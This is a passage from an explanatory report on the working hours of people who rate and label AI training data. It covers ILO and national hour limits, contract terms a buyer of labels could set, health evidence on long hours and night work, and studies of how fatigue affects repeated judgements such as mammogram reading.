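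Article 5 gives people the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this should let an exhausted driver disconnect without penalty. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, but the reading is plausible, because such a driver could crash within minutes. A rater would find the argument harder to make, because the harm from long hours at a desk builds up slowly and a tenth hour of comparing poems isn't an imminent danger. Article 5 probably offers more to someone rating violent footage, and De Stefano mentions online workers exposed to harmful content.

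Article 23 requires countries to treat platform workers at least as well as others with the same employment status. An employed rater should therefore get the ordinary national limits on hours. A self-employed rater is entitled only to the same treatment as other self-employed people, who usually have no limit on their hours.

The Convention isn't in force yet. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so when it was adopted, the earliest possible date was June 2027. Once in force, it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify it in December 2026.

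Older ILO conventions contain numerical limits. The Hours of Work (Commerce and Offices) Convention of 1930 limits work to eight hours a day and 48 a week, but allows days of up to ten hours if the weekly total stays within 48. A 1957 convention guarantees workers in shops and offices 24 consecutive hours of rest a week. The Night Work Convention of 1990 provides for health assessments and transfers to day work, and an accompanying non-binding recommendation suggests a normal maximum of eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work.

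These older conventions protect employees, so neither they nor the new treaty gives a self-employed rater a numerical limit. Kenya, the Philippines and the United States also aren't bound by the conventions of 1930 or 1990, because they haven't ratified them.

### Limits in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States

For most raters outside the EU, then, national law matters more than any treaty. The main rules for adult employees in three countries are:

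| | Kenya | Philippines | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hours | 52 a week, over six days | 8 a day | No maximum; overtime pay usually starts after 40 a week |
| Maximum with overtime | 116 in two weeks | No general weekly maximum | None |
| Weekly rest | One day in seven | 24 hours after six working days | None |
| Night work | Up to 60 normal hours a week, or 144 in two weeks with overtime | At least 10% extra pay from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.; health assessments | No general limit |

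Kenya's limits come from a general wages order of 1982, which covers industries that have no order of their own. Some Kenyan men reported 229 paid hours a month, or about 53 a week, which is slightly more than the normal week but well below the maximum with overtime.

Kenya's night rule is the reverse of the EU's. It allows night workers to average 72 hours a week including overtime, compared with 58 for everyone else. The drafters may have been thinking of night watchmen, who can spend much of a shift waiting. But the rule can also cover a rater who spends the night comparing answers, without those quiet periods.

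Philippine law mostly makes long hours and night work more expensive instead of prohibiting them. An employer must pay at least 25% extra for overtime on an ordinary day, on top of the premium for night work. This gives firms a reason to keep shifts short, although badly paid raters have reason to want long shifts for the overtime pay.

American federal law relies even more heavily on pay. An employer can schedule an adult for 70 hours a week, at night, as long as it pays any overtime due, and many salaried professionals aren't entitled to overtime pay. Some states add rules on meal breaks or days of rest. Independent contractors generally fall outside these rules in all three countries.

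### Hours that nobody adds up

Suppose a rater works 25 hours a week on each of three platforms. The rater works 75 hours in total, but each company records only 25. If the rater is a contractor, none of the three has to limit the hours. If the rater is an employee of all three, each company is within the 48-hour weekly average when it counts only its own hours, and the Court of Justice hasn't yet decided whether separate employers must add their hours together.

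The companies also don't know how many hours their raters work elsewhere. Raters have little reason to tell one platform about another if they might lose work by doing so. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from collecting personal data while someone isn't offering or performing platform work, so a company can't just monitor what its raters do after logging off. That protects raters' privacy, but it also prevents the company from seeing whether a rater who logs in at 8 p.m. has already worked all day.

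Public authorities won't necessarily see a rater's total hours either. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that platforms will have to declare work in the country where it happens. That should help inspectors find the platforms, but to add up one person's hours, they would have to match individual records from several companies.

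Under the Platform Work Directive, people can obtain the data that a platform generates about their work, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to someone else. A rater could use this right to combine logs from several platforms, perhaps through a union. But each rater would have to choose to do this, and those working the longest hours may be the least willing to reveal them.

The EU has solved a version of this problem for lorry drivers by adding up their hours for all employers and requiring each employer to ask in writing about work done for the others. Drivers also carry a personal card that records their driving in whatever vehicle they use. A similar system for raters would be technically easy, since they already work on computers, but rival platforms would have to cooperate and raters would have to accept another form of surveillance. The case for it is also weaker, because tired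 drivers can kill other people.

### What a client can require

An AI developer that buys labels can set working-time limits by contract where the law doesn't. Many electronics brands already require their suppliers to follow an industry code that caps the working week at 60 hours, except in emergencies, and guarantees one day off in seven. An AI developer could apply a stricter limit to a labelling firm in Nairobi as easily as to one in Lisbon.

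For the limit to work, the contract would also need to require:

- records of when each shift and break started and ended
- access to those records, and to raters themselves, for independent auditors
- the same terms for any subcontractor
- the time since the start of the shift, delivered with each label

The last item would give developers the information that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found missing from public preference datasets. It could identify each rater by a code instead of a name.

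Price and deadlines matter as much as the wording of the limit. A supplier that has promised 100,000 comparisons by Monday, at a price that leaves no money for extra staff, will be tempted to break the limit and falsify the records. Factory auditors have often found false timesheets.

Such clauses are also awkward to enforce. Raters usually aren't parties to the contract between client and supplier, so they may have no right to enforce it. The client's strongest sanction is to end the contract, which can hurt the people the clause was meant to protect. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta stopped working with Sama. A better contract would require the supplier to correct the problem and pay raters what they are owed before the client could terminate.

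A client may also worry, with some reason, that controlling a supplier's shifts will make it look like the raters' employer. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for Sama to pursue a case against Meta in Kenya. But a clause that caps working time and leaves the supplier to arrange the shifts gives the client much less control than assigning them directly. Such a clause also can't limit work that raters do for other companies, so even a client with good records from its supplier may be buying labels from people who have already worked elsewhere that day.

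## What long hours and night work do to health

Nobody seems to have followed AI raters for long enough to see whether long hours make them ill, so the health evidence for limiting working time comes from studies of other groups, such as civil servants, hospital staff and the general working population. The evidence is strongest for stroke and heart disease among people who work at least 55 hours a week, but researchers disagree about how reliable even that evidence is.

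### The estimate of 745,000 deaths

The most widely quoted figure comes from a joint project of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the ILO. *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021) attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week. Of these, 398,441 were from stroke and 346,753 from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle.

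Death certificates don't record working hours, so no one could count these deaths directly. The researchers instead combined estimates of how dangerous long hours are, how many people work them, and how many people die of each disease.

The risk estimates came from two reviews of earlier research. For heart disease, *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease* (Li, Pega and colleagues, 2020) covered 37 studies with 768,751 participants. Li and colleagues gave most weight to cohort studies, in which researchers ask people about their hours and then follow their health, in some cases for decades. The comparison group worked 35 to 40 hours a week. The review left out people who worked fewer hours, because some of them do so due to poor health.

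In the reviews, people who worked 55 hours or more a week had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked standard hours (relative risks of 1.35 and 1.17).

The project used 2,324 surveys from 154 countries, mostly official labour force surveys, to find out how many people work such hours. The surveys covered hours in second jobs as well as main ones. In 2016, 488 million people, or 8.9% of the population aged 15 and over, worked at least 55 hours a week.

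A single survey records people's working hours at one point in time, but heart disease takes years to develop. The researchers used a second set of surveys, which track the same people over time, to estimate how likely workers were to move between short and long weeks. They used those probabilities to simulate working lives for an artificial population in each country. They assumed that long hours take about ten years to cause a death, so for deaths in 2016 they looked at the simulated hours from 2001 to 2010.

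Finally, they calculated the share of deaths due to long hours for each combination of country, sex and age group, multiplied it by WHO's estimate of total deaths in that group, and added up the results.

### Calculating the share of deaths

That share is called the population-attributable fraction. Suppose the risk of stroke at standard hours is 1. If a share *p* of the population works long hours, at a relative risk of *RR*, their extra risk raises the average to 1 + p(RR − 1). The attributable fraction is the extra part divided by the whole:

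p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With 8.9% of people working long hours, this gives:

- Stroke: 0.089 × 0.35 = 0.031, and 0.031 ÷ 1.031 = 3.0%
- Heart disease: 0.089 × 0.17 = 0.015, and 0.015 ÷ 1.015 = 1.5%

Stroke killed about 5.7 million people in 2016 and ischaemic heart disease killed about 9.4 million, so these fractions imply roughly 314,000 deaths. The published fractions are more than twice as high, at 6.9% for stroke and 3.7% for heart disease.

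Most of the difference probably comes from the ten-year window. Pega and colleagues classified each simulated person by the longest hours they worked in any year of the window. Someone who worked 55 hours a week in 2002 and 38 hours in the rest of the window counts as having worked long hours. Far more people have worked long hours in at least one year out of ten than work them now. Calculating by age, sex and country also matters, because groups with many deaths count for more. To get the published fractions from the simple formula, *p* would have to be about 22% instead of 8.9%.

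One reason to use each person's longest hours is that if a year of long hours starts to damage someone's arteries, the damage may remain after the hours fall. Pega and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may have inflated the total number of deaths. The number fell substantially when they instead used the band in which each person spent the most years.

The stroke figure has another weakness. The relative risk of 1.35 comes from strokes that people survived, because the evidence on fatal strokes was too weak to use. The project then applied it to deaths, assuming that long hours raise the risks of fatal and non-fatal stroke equally.

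The published margin of error also looks too narrow. For heart disease, it runs from about 320,000 to 374,000 deaths. But the review's 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is 1.05 to 1.31. Putting those two values into the formula with *p* at 22% gives about 100,000 to 600,000 deaths. Even if long hours do cause these diseases, the figure of 745,000 is best read as a rough indication of scale.

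### Weeks of 41 to 54 hours

The two reviews also covered shorter weeks, which are more relevant to a 48-hour limit. The table gives relative risks compared with working 35 to 40 hours a week, with confidence intervals in brackets. The stroke figures come from the project's stroke review, as Pega and colleagues report them.

| Weekly hours | Death from heart disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 41–48 | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) |
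| 49–54 | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) | 1.13 (1.00–1.28) |
| 55 or more | 1.17 (1.05–1.31) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) |

The reviewers found "sufficient evidence" of harm only at 55 hours or more. They found "limited evidence" for stroke at 49 to 54 hours and "inadequate evidence" for the other three results, which means that the studies don't show whether or not there is harm.

There is little sign of harm below 48 hours of work a week, some sign of extra strokes just above that, and a clearer increase from 55 hours. Li and colleagues say there may be a threshold for heart disease, but that the evidence is too thin to confirm one. Stroke risk seems to rise gradually instead.

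These studies don't identify 48 hours as a threshold for harm. The number is much older than the research. The Treaty of Versailles called for an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week in 1919, after labour movements had campaigned over working hours for decades. It is still a reasonable limit for protecting health, because it keeps people a few hours below the point where the evidence of harm becomes fairly strong. The studies give little basis for setting the limit at 45 hours instead, or for concluding that 52 hours is safe.

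The EU's limit is an average, so employers can schedule many weeks above 55 hours if quieter ones balance them. The studies are little help in judging such schedules because they mostly group people by the hours they report. A rater who alternates between 60-hour and 30-hour weeks could fall into the highest or lowest group, depending on the survey question and the week they answer it. No one knows whether the quieter weeks undo any harm from the long ones.

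### The dispute over heart disease

Kivimäki, Virtanen and colleagues (2020) argued in *The WHO/ILO report on long working hours and ischaemic heart disease* that the WHO/ILO reviewers had misapplied their own rules for judging evidence. Kivimäki led a large 2015 analysis that supplied many of the studies in the WHO/ILO review, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret data they share.

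The apparent effect of long hours on heart disease may come mostly from the weaker studies. In studies with a high risk of bias, people who worked at least 55 hours a week had a relative risk of developing heart disease of 1.20. In the better studies it was 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.25, which is compatible with no effect.

The other objection is that the harm may be limited to people of low socioeconomic status (usually measured by income, education or job grade). In the WHO/ILO review, their relative risk was 1.43, compared with 1.10 for people in the middle and 0.94 for those at the top. Kivimäki and colleagues added a newer study and found a relative risk of 0.85 for people in high-status jobs, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.13. They concluded that any claim of harm should cover only low-status occupations.

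The WHO/ILO researchers published a reply defending their rating. According to a later summary by Pega and colleagues, the data on socioeconomic status came only from high-income countries in Europe, and the experts considered them inconclusive for a worldwide estimate. They also accepted that the quality of the work might matter as well as its length.

*Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (Rugulies 2024), an editorial by one of the reply's co-authors, describes a further disagreement about whether to adjust for smoking, diet and exercise. If smokers happen to take jobs with long hours, researchers should adjust for smoking, or they will blame the hours for damage done by cigarettes. But if long hours lead people to smoke, the same adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. Both are probably true to some extent, and researchers can't separate them if they record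 hours and smoking only once.

The objection about study quality isn't decisive, because the gap between 1.20 and 1.08 could easily be due to chance. It is still damaging, because the project estimated deaths only where a result was statistically significant. For death from heart disease, the better studies gave a relative risk of 1.12, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.26, which narrowly misses significance. Using only those studies, the project couldn't have attributed any heart disease deaths to long hours under its own rules.

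The point about socioeconomic status has some independent support. Hannerz and colleagues (2018) followed about 146,000 Danish workers and compared those who worked more than 48 hours a week with those who worked 32 to 40. The relative risk of heart disease was 1.07 overall, which could be due to chance, and 1.27 among workers of low socioeconomic status (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). But the difference between the status groups wasn't statistically significant.

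The evidence on stroke has drawn less criticism, but it isn't consistent either. In another Danish study, Hannerz's group found no overall increase in strokes among people who worked long hours, but did find more haemorrhagic strokes, in which a blood vessel bursts. According to Rugulies, a French study published in 2023 found the same pattern, with no increase in the more common type of stroke, in which a clot blocks a vessel. *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases*, a separate review that included only four studies of long hours and stroke-related disease, rated the evidence inadequate. If long hours mainly cause the rarer type of stroke, applying 1.35 to all stroke deaths would exaggerate the total.

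### How long hours could cause illness

Researchers have proposed two main routes from long hours to heart disease and stroke. The first is a direct response to stress. When someone works hard for long periods, the body keeps releasing stress hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol. Li and colleagues explain that over the years this can keep blood pressure high and encourage fatty deposits in the arteries. Some of the best evidence comes from animals. In experiments on macaques, chronic social stress made these deposits grow, and drugs that block the effects of adrenaline prevented that growth. The experiments show that the mechanism is possible, but not that a 55-hour week is stressful enough to trigger it in people.

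Long hours can also harm health by changing people's behaviour. People with little free time may smoke or drink more, eat worse and exercise less. They may also sleep less, which Li and colleagues list as a risk factor for heart disease in its own right. A rater who works 12 hours a day, six days a week, has 12 hours left each working day for sleep, meals, travel, children and everything else, and sleep is often the easiest to cut.

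Sitting is part of the second route and is especially relevant to raters. Nearly every extra hour a rater works is spent in a chair, whereas longer hours for a nurse or a builder usually mean more time on their feet. Raters who work at home also miss any walking they would do on a commute.

How much a shift limit could help depends on whether the harm comes mostly from lost sleep or from stress caused by the work itself. If it comes mostly from lost sleep, guaranteed rest between shifts should help a good deal, but if it comes mostly from stress, a shorter day at a faster pace might help very little.

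### Depression

The same project reviewed the evidence on depression and found it much weaker. *The effect of exposure to long working hours on depression* (Rugulies, Sørensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 17 studies of people who worked 55 hours or more a week. Their odds of becoming depressed were 1.08 times those of people working standard hours, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.24. The results for 41 to 48 hours (1.05) and 49 to 54 hours (1.06) were almost the same. The reviewers rated the evidence low-quality and inadequate in every band, and advised against estimating how much depression long hours cause.

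This doesn't show that long hours are harmless to mental health. Most of the studies checked for depression only at the start and at one later follow-up, so they probably missed people who became depressed and recovered in between. Many also had no information on whether participants had been depressed earlier in life.

In another large analysis, Virtanen and colleagues (2018) got a somewhat different result. They counted general psychological distress as well as depression and found a small increase with long hours (odds ratio 1.14). The odds ratio was 1.50 in Asian studies, 1.11 in European ones and 0.95 in North American ones. Distress is more common than clinical depression and therefore easier to detect, which might explain why the overall result was clearer. The regional differences could reflect how much choice people have about their hours, though that is a guess.

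Individual studies also disagree. *Overtime Work as a Predictor of Major Depressive Episode*, a five-year follow-up of British civil servants, found a link between overtime and depression. Adjusting for physical illness, smoking, alcohol, job strain and support at work barely changed it. The researchers couldn't explain the link from their data, but suggested that conflict between work and family, or difficulty unwinding after work, might contribute.

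For raters who label disturbing material, a study would also have to separate the effect of the hours from that of the content.

### Night work

In 2019 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified night shift work as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). It had put shift work that disrupts the body clock in the same category in 2007. Studies had linked night work to cancers of the breast, prostate and bowel, but IARC considered this evidence limited because bias or other causes could explain the link. Stronger evidence came from experiments on animals kept under shifted light-dark cycles, and from research into how disrupted body clocks affect tumour growth.

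The classification describes how confident IARC is that night work can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Red meat is in the same group. The classification doesn't mean that a night rater's risk is large, or that a few late shifts are dangerous.

Evidence on heart disease has grown in recent years, and Rugulies summarises the main studies. Torquati and colleagues (2018) found that, after the first five years of shift work, each additional five years was associated with a 7% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Su and colleagues (2021) found a 15% higher risk of cardiovascular death among night workers, but they combined only four studies.

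The most informative studies use payroll records, which show the nights people worked without relying on memory. In Denmark, Vestergaard and colleagues (2023) used daily payroll data on healthcare workers and found a higher risk of heart disease among men who worked nights, but not among women. Kader and colleagues (2022) followed healthcare workers in Stockholm and found more heart disease among those who worked permanent or frequent nights. A related study of Stockholm healthcare workers found more strokes and similar diseases among those who worked many nights in a row.

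It is still uncertain whether night work raises the risk of cardiovascular disease. In a 2024 German study, Jankowiak and colleagues gave participants thorough medical examinations, then followed them for five years. Compared with people who did no night work, the risk was 19% higher for those who did a little, 32% higher for those who did a moderate amount and 14% higher for those who did the most. If night work raised the risk, the last group should have had the highest. But so few people fell ill that all three results could be due to chance. People who cope badly with nights may also have switched to day work, leaving an unusually healthy group among those who did the most.

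The most immediate problem with night work is lost sleep. *Working Time Arrangements as Potential Risk Factors for Ischemic Heart Disease*, the plan for a large Danish study, lists short sleep and a mismatch with the body clock among the usual drawbacks of night work. Someone who finishes at 6 a.m. has to sleep while their body is preparing to be awake, often in daylight and noise. They tend to sleep less than they would at night, and days off may not help much if they return to their family's daytime routine. Lost sleep also affects how well people do their jobs, so it matters for the quality of raters' labels as well as for their health.

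The Directive's limits on night work only loosely match this evidence. They cap night work at an average of eight hours in 24, but the studies mostly compare how many nights people work and for how many years, and don't show that an eight-hour night is safer than a nine-hour one. If the Stockholm finding about consecutive nights holds up, it would support a limit on them, which the Directive sets only through its weekly rest requirement. The Directive's health assessments seem well chosen, since they might catch people who are coping badly before several years have passed.

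### The 2026 estimate for stress at work

In April 2026 the ILO published a broader estimate. Fortune (2026) reports that it linked 840,088 deaths a year to five psychosocial risks, meaning risks that come from how employers organise work and treat people:

- long working hours
- job strain, or high demands with little control
- effort that is out of proportion to the reward
- job insecurity
- workplace bullying

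The ILO also estimated that people lose nearly 45 million years of healthy life to these risks each year, and that the resulting losses equal 1.37% of the world's economic output.

This figure already includes long hours, so adding it to the 745,000 would count many deaths twice. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the deaths from the other four risks, because the new estimate covers mental disorders and cardiovascular disease, while the older one covered only ischaemic heart disease and stroke in 2016. The five risks also tend to occur together. A rater with a one-month contract, a 60-hour week and a manager who shouts is exposed to at least three of them, and if that rater had a heart attack, it would be hard to say which risk caused it.

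Earlier ILO research found that more than a third of workers worldwide work more than 48 hours a week. Many of them presumably work fewer than 55 hours, the range where the evidence on health effects is weakest, so better research on weeks of 49 to 54 hours would be especially valuable.

### How far the results apply to raters

The clearest findings concern people who work at least 55 hours a week, and most raters in the available surveys don't report that much rating work. Even the Kenyan men with 229 paid hours in a month averaged slightly under 55 a week. But the WHO/ILO reviews counted hours from second jobs, so a rater with three 25-hour jobs belongs in their highest band. The health effects presumably don't depend on whether the hours are worked for one company or several.

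How many people long hours would harm depends heavily on age. The estimated death rates rise steeply up to about age 70, and many raters at outsourcing firms are young. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people in their early thirties have a stroke each year. A relative risk of 1.35 would raise that to 27, or seven extra strokes. If the starting rate were 300, as it might be for people in their sixties, the same relative risk would add 105. For a young workforce, the harm in any one year would therefore be small.

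Pega and colleagues cite French research in which the extra heart disease and strokes appeared only after ten years of long hours. Few people have rated chatbot answers for that long, and many have contracts that last only months. For them, the main danger is that a year or two of rating will be part of a longer working life with too many hours and too little sleep.

Raters' socioeconomic status is unclear. Lawyers and bankers who write rubrics would probably count as high-status, a group in which the studies give little reason to expect extra heart disease. A labeller in Nairobi might have a degree but low pay and no job security. Because the data on status come from Europe, they can't show whether the labeller's risk is closer to the 0.94 for high-status workers or the 1.43 for low-status ones.

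A more general problem is that the heart disease review covered studies only from the Americas, Europe and WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes Japan and Australia. It had none from Africa or from WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India. Yet Pega and colleagues attributed about 160,000 heart disease deaths to long hours in the South-East Asia region, more than in any other. Their estimate depends on long hours being as dangerous there as in the places researchers have studied. Long hours could be more dangerous where people have less access to treatment for high blood pressure, or where the journey home takes two hours.

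Rating also differs from the average job in ways that could raise or lower the risk. Raters don't lift heavy loads or breathe in dust, but they sit all day, and many work against a timer with little say over the pace, which is close to what researchers mean by job strain. For a rater in their twenties, poor sleep and distress are likely to appear long before heart disease, although the evidence that long hours cause depression is weak. An employer could check for these early problems fairly inexpensively by asking raters how they sleep and comparing the answers with their shift records, provided that no one lost shifts for answering honestly.

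## How tiredness affects repeated judgements

Tiredness could affect a rater's labels within a day. For decades, psychologists have studied how time on task, lost sleep and time of day affect performance, mostly with simple laboratory tests, and they have often found large effects. It is less clear how much these effects matter when skilled people do their real jobs. Some of the best evidence on this comes from breast screening. The most famous evidence, which is also the most disputed, comes from parole hearings.

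### Time on task

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He had people watch a dial whose single hand jumped forward slightly once a second. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped twice as far, and the observer had to report it. Over a two-hour session, observers detected a smaller share of these double jumps after the first 30 minutes. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, later experiments with other tasks found declines after as little as five minutes.

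The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over time on a task that requires sustained attention. It is one kind of time-on-task effect, a change in performance as a session of the same work continues. Performance can also improve during a session as people warm up.

The most widely held explanation for the decline is that attention is a limited resource, and that a demanding task uses it up faster than the person can restore it. A rival explanation is that the task is too dull, so the mind wanders. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of the boredom theory couldn't explain why people find such an undemanding task tiring and stressful. More recent theories combine the two ideas. In these, people gradually lose control over where their attention goes, but the attention itself doesn't run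 out. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes the debate as still open.

Theories of why repeated judgements get worse suggest different remedies for raters. If attention runs out, raters need rest, but if they are bored, a change of task might work just as well.

A further possibility is that people see as well as before but become less willing to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two things. Suppose a labeller is looking for harmful posts. Let H be the share of harmful posts they flag and F the share of harmless posts they flag by mistake, and let z convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

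- ability to tell the posts apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- reluctance to flag: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

At the start of a session, the labeller flags 80% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.4. If c then rises to 0.6 while d′ stays the same, the labeller flags 74% of harmful posts and 3.3% of harmless ones. In 1,000 posts of which ten are harmful, false alarms fall from about 50 to 32, while missed harmful posts rise from 2 to 2.6 on average. Total errors fall by a third, but the labeller is worse at catching harmful posts, the task that matters most to the company. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the labeller had improved during the session.

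### Lost sleep

The classic experiment on short nights is Van Dongen and colleagues' *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003). The researchers let 48 healthy adults spend eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, or kept them awake for three days. Participants repeatedly took tests of attention and thinking. In the main test, they pressed a button whenever a signal appeared. Researchers usually count a reaction slower than half a second as a lapse.

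Lapses increased throughout the two weeks in both short-sleep groups, and faster with four hours in bed than with six. By the end, both groups had deficits as large as those of people kept awake for up to two nights. But they barely noticed their decline, and their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at the start, then only slightly, and didn't differ clearly between the two groups.

The groups were small, with about a dozen people in each, and pressing a button is much duller than judging a chatbot. Still, the finding about self-awareness suggests that it is risky to let raters decide when they are too tired to continue. A rater who has slept five hours a night for two weeks may sincerely report feeling fine. It would be better to ask raters how many hours they slept than how alert they feel.

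*A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles to compare how going without sleep for up to 48 hours affects different abilities. Lapses in simple attention got worse by about 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only about 0.13, which could be due to chance. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used very short smartphone tests, also found the largest effect on simple attention.

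Someone who has missed a night's sleep can apparently still solve a hard problem, perhaps because an interesting problem helps to keep them alert. But expert rating also takes attention. A tired accountant who can still recognise a bad balance sheet might miss a wrong number in the middle of a long one.

Sleep loss also makes performance more uneven, according to *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*, a 2025 review. A sleepy rater may therefore label most items normally and a few almost at random. Checking ten of that person's labels could easily miss the problem.

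### Time of day and long shifts

Two processes mostly determine how sleepy people are. The need for sleep builds up with each hour awake, and the body clock makes people more alert by day and sleepier at night. For most of a normal day the two roughly cancel out. In a 2026 experiment, *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested participants performed about equally well throughout 16 waking hours. Participants on a short sleep schedule were less vigilant and slower to process information early in the morning after 21 hours awake, when both processes were pushing them towards sleep.

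A rested person who starts rating at 9 a.m. shouldn't be short of sleep by 7 p.m., though ten hours of the same work may have tired them in other ways. Someone who has been up since 7 a.m. and is still rating at 4 a.m. has been awake for 21 hours, like the participants in the experiment.

Night workers have usually also slept less. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 studies that used the same sleepiness scale. People were sleepier on night shifts than on day shifts, and least sleepy on afternoon shifts. Sleepiness also increased with shift length.

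Researchers have also looked at injuries, because feeling sleepy doesn't prove that people make mistakes. In *Shift work, safety and productivity*, Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled the available data. After allowing for how many people were at work, they found that risk rose slightly between the second and fifth hours of a shift. It later climbed increasingly steeply, and in the twelfth hour it was more than double the average for the first eight. The risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts.

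A newer review, *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021), combined studies of accidents, near-accidents and injuries and found a smaller effect. Working more than 12 hours a day had a relative risk of 1.24 (confidence interval 1.11 to 1.40). The estimate for more than 55 hours a week was also 1.24, but its interval ran from 0.98 to 1.57, so that increase could be due to chance. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, because if the risk doubles only in the last hour or so of a long shift, the average for the whole shift rises much less.

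*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* covered more than 18,000 injured hospital employees and compared each person's shifts before the injury with their shifts at another time. This removes the effect of differences between people, such as how careful they are. Injuries were more likely during long shifts and in the shift after a night shift, but the number of night shifts in the previous week made no difference.

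*Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, a study of nurses and assistant nurses published in July 2026, found that people who always worked nights had about the same overall injury risk as people who always worked days. Nurses who rotated between day, evening and night shifts had a 20% higher risk than nurses who always worked nights. Among assistant nurses, the difference was 42%. Permanent night workers may have adjusted better, or people who couldn't cope with nights may have left. Hospitals also do less at night, so there are fewer chances to get hurt.

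Injuries are only a rough guide to the quality of judgements. An alert nurse can still hurt their back because they lifted more patients that evening. For raters, the most useful finding is probably the steep rise in injuries late in long shifts, because it suggests that cutting a 12-hour shift to ten hours would do more good than cutting an eight-hour shift to six.

### Two specialists and a million mammograms

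Reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, resembles rating AI training data more closely than nursing does. A specialist looks at one case after another on a screen and makes a decision about each. Specialists detect cancer in fewer than one in 100 women screened.

In England two specialists examine each woman's images independently. If their attention declines during a batch and both read it in the same order, both will be least attentive for the same women. If one of them reads it in reverse, each woman should get at least one fairly fresh reader. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in the CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres, and software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or opposite orders.

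The change made no clear difference to cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so any gain was probably smaller than the 0.05 points the researchers had hoped for before the trial.

One explanation is that the batches were too short. The median batch covered 35 women, and reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is about when the performance of Mackworth's observers began to decline. The trial also didn't record how long readers had been at work, how many breaks they took or how tired they felt, so it can't show what happens at the end of a ten-hour day.

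In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data to study longer sessions. Many readers had read several batches in a row, so the researchers could track their performance over the cases of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading 200 cases took most readers over two hours.

| | Start of session | 200th woman |
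|---|---|---|
| Women the reader would recall for tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

Cancer detection didn't change significantly, so the fall in recalls came from fewer false alarms. Readers became faster and, overall, more accurate. The pattern was the same whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women at the start and end of a batch don't explain it.

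The English study does not rule out a fall in detection. Its odds ratio for detecting a cancer is 0.998 for every five extra women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, that compounds to 4% lower odds, with a range from 11% lower to 2% higher. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, found that readers detected 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases and gave 19% fewer false alarms. The two studies' estimates for detection are almost the same, although the studies are usually contrasted because only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant.

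The researchers' preferred explanation for both studies is that, as a session goes on, readers search each image for slightly less time and need stronger signs before they recall someone. At the start, they recall women with such faint signs that becoming stricter mostly removes false alarms.

These readers also work under much better conditions than most raters. They are trained specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year, they know that a mistake could be fatal, and they set their own pace and breaks. Readers can stop when they feel tired, so the data leave out some of the hours when they would have performed worst. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, whose performance showed little sign of decline at low or medium workloads but did decline at high ones. A rater with five minutes to judge an essay-length text may be more like the busy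 baggage screeners than the breast specialists.

Other radiologists do seem to get worse late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Senior doctors found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours of these shifts, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues examined about 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts, and towards the end of shifts. Harder cases arriving in the evening could explain some of this. But experts could still read well for two hours without a break and badly after ten hours at work.

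### Judges before and after lunch

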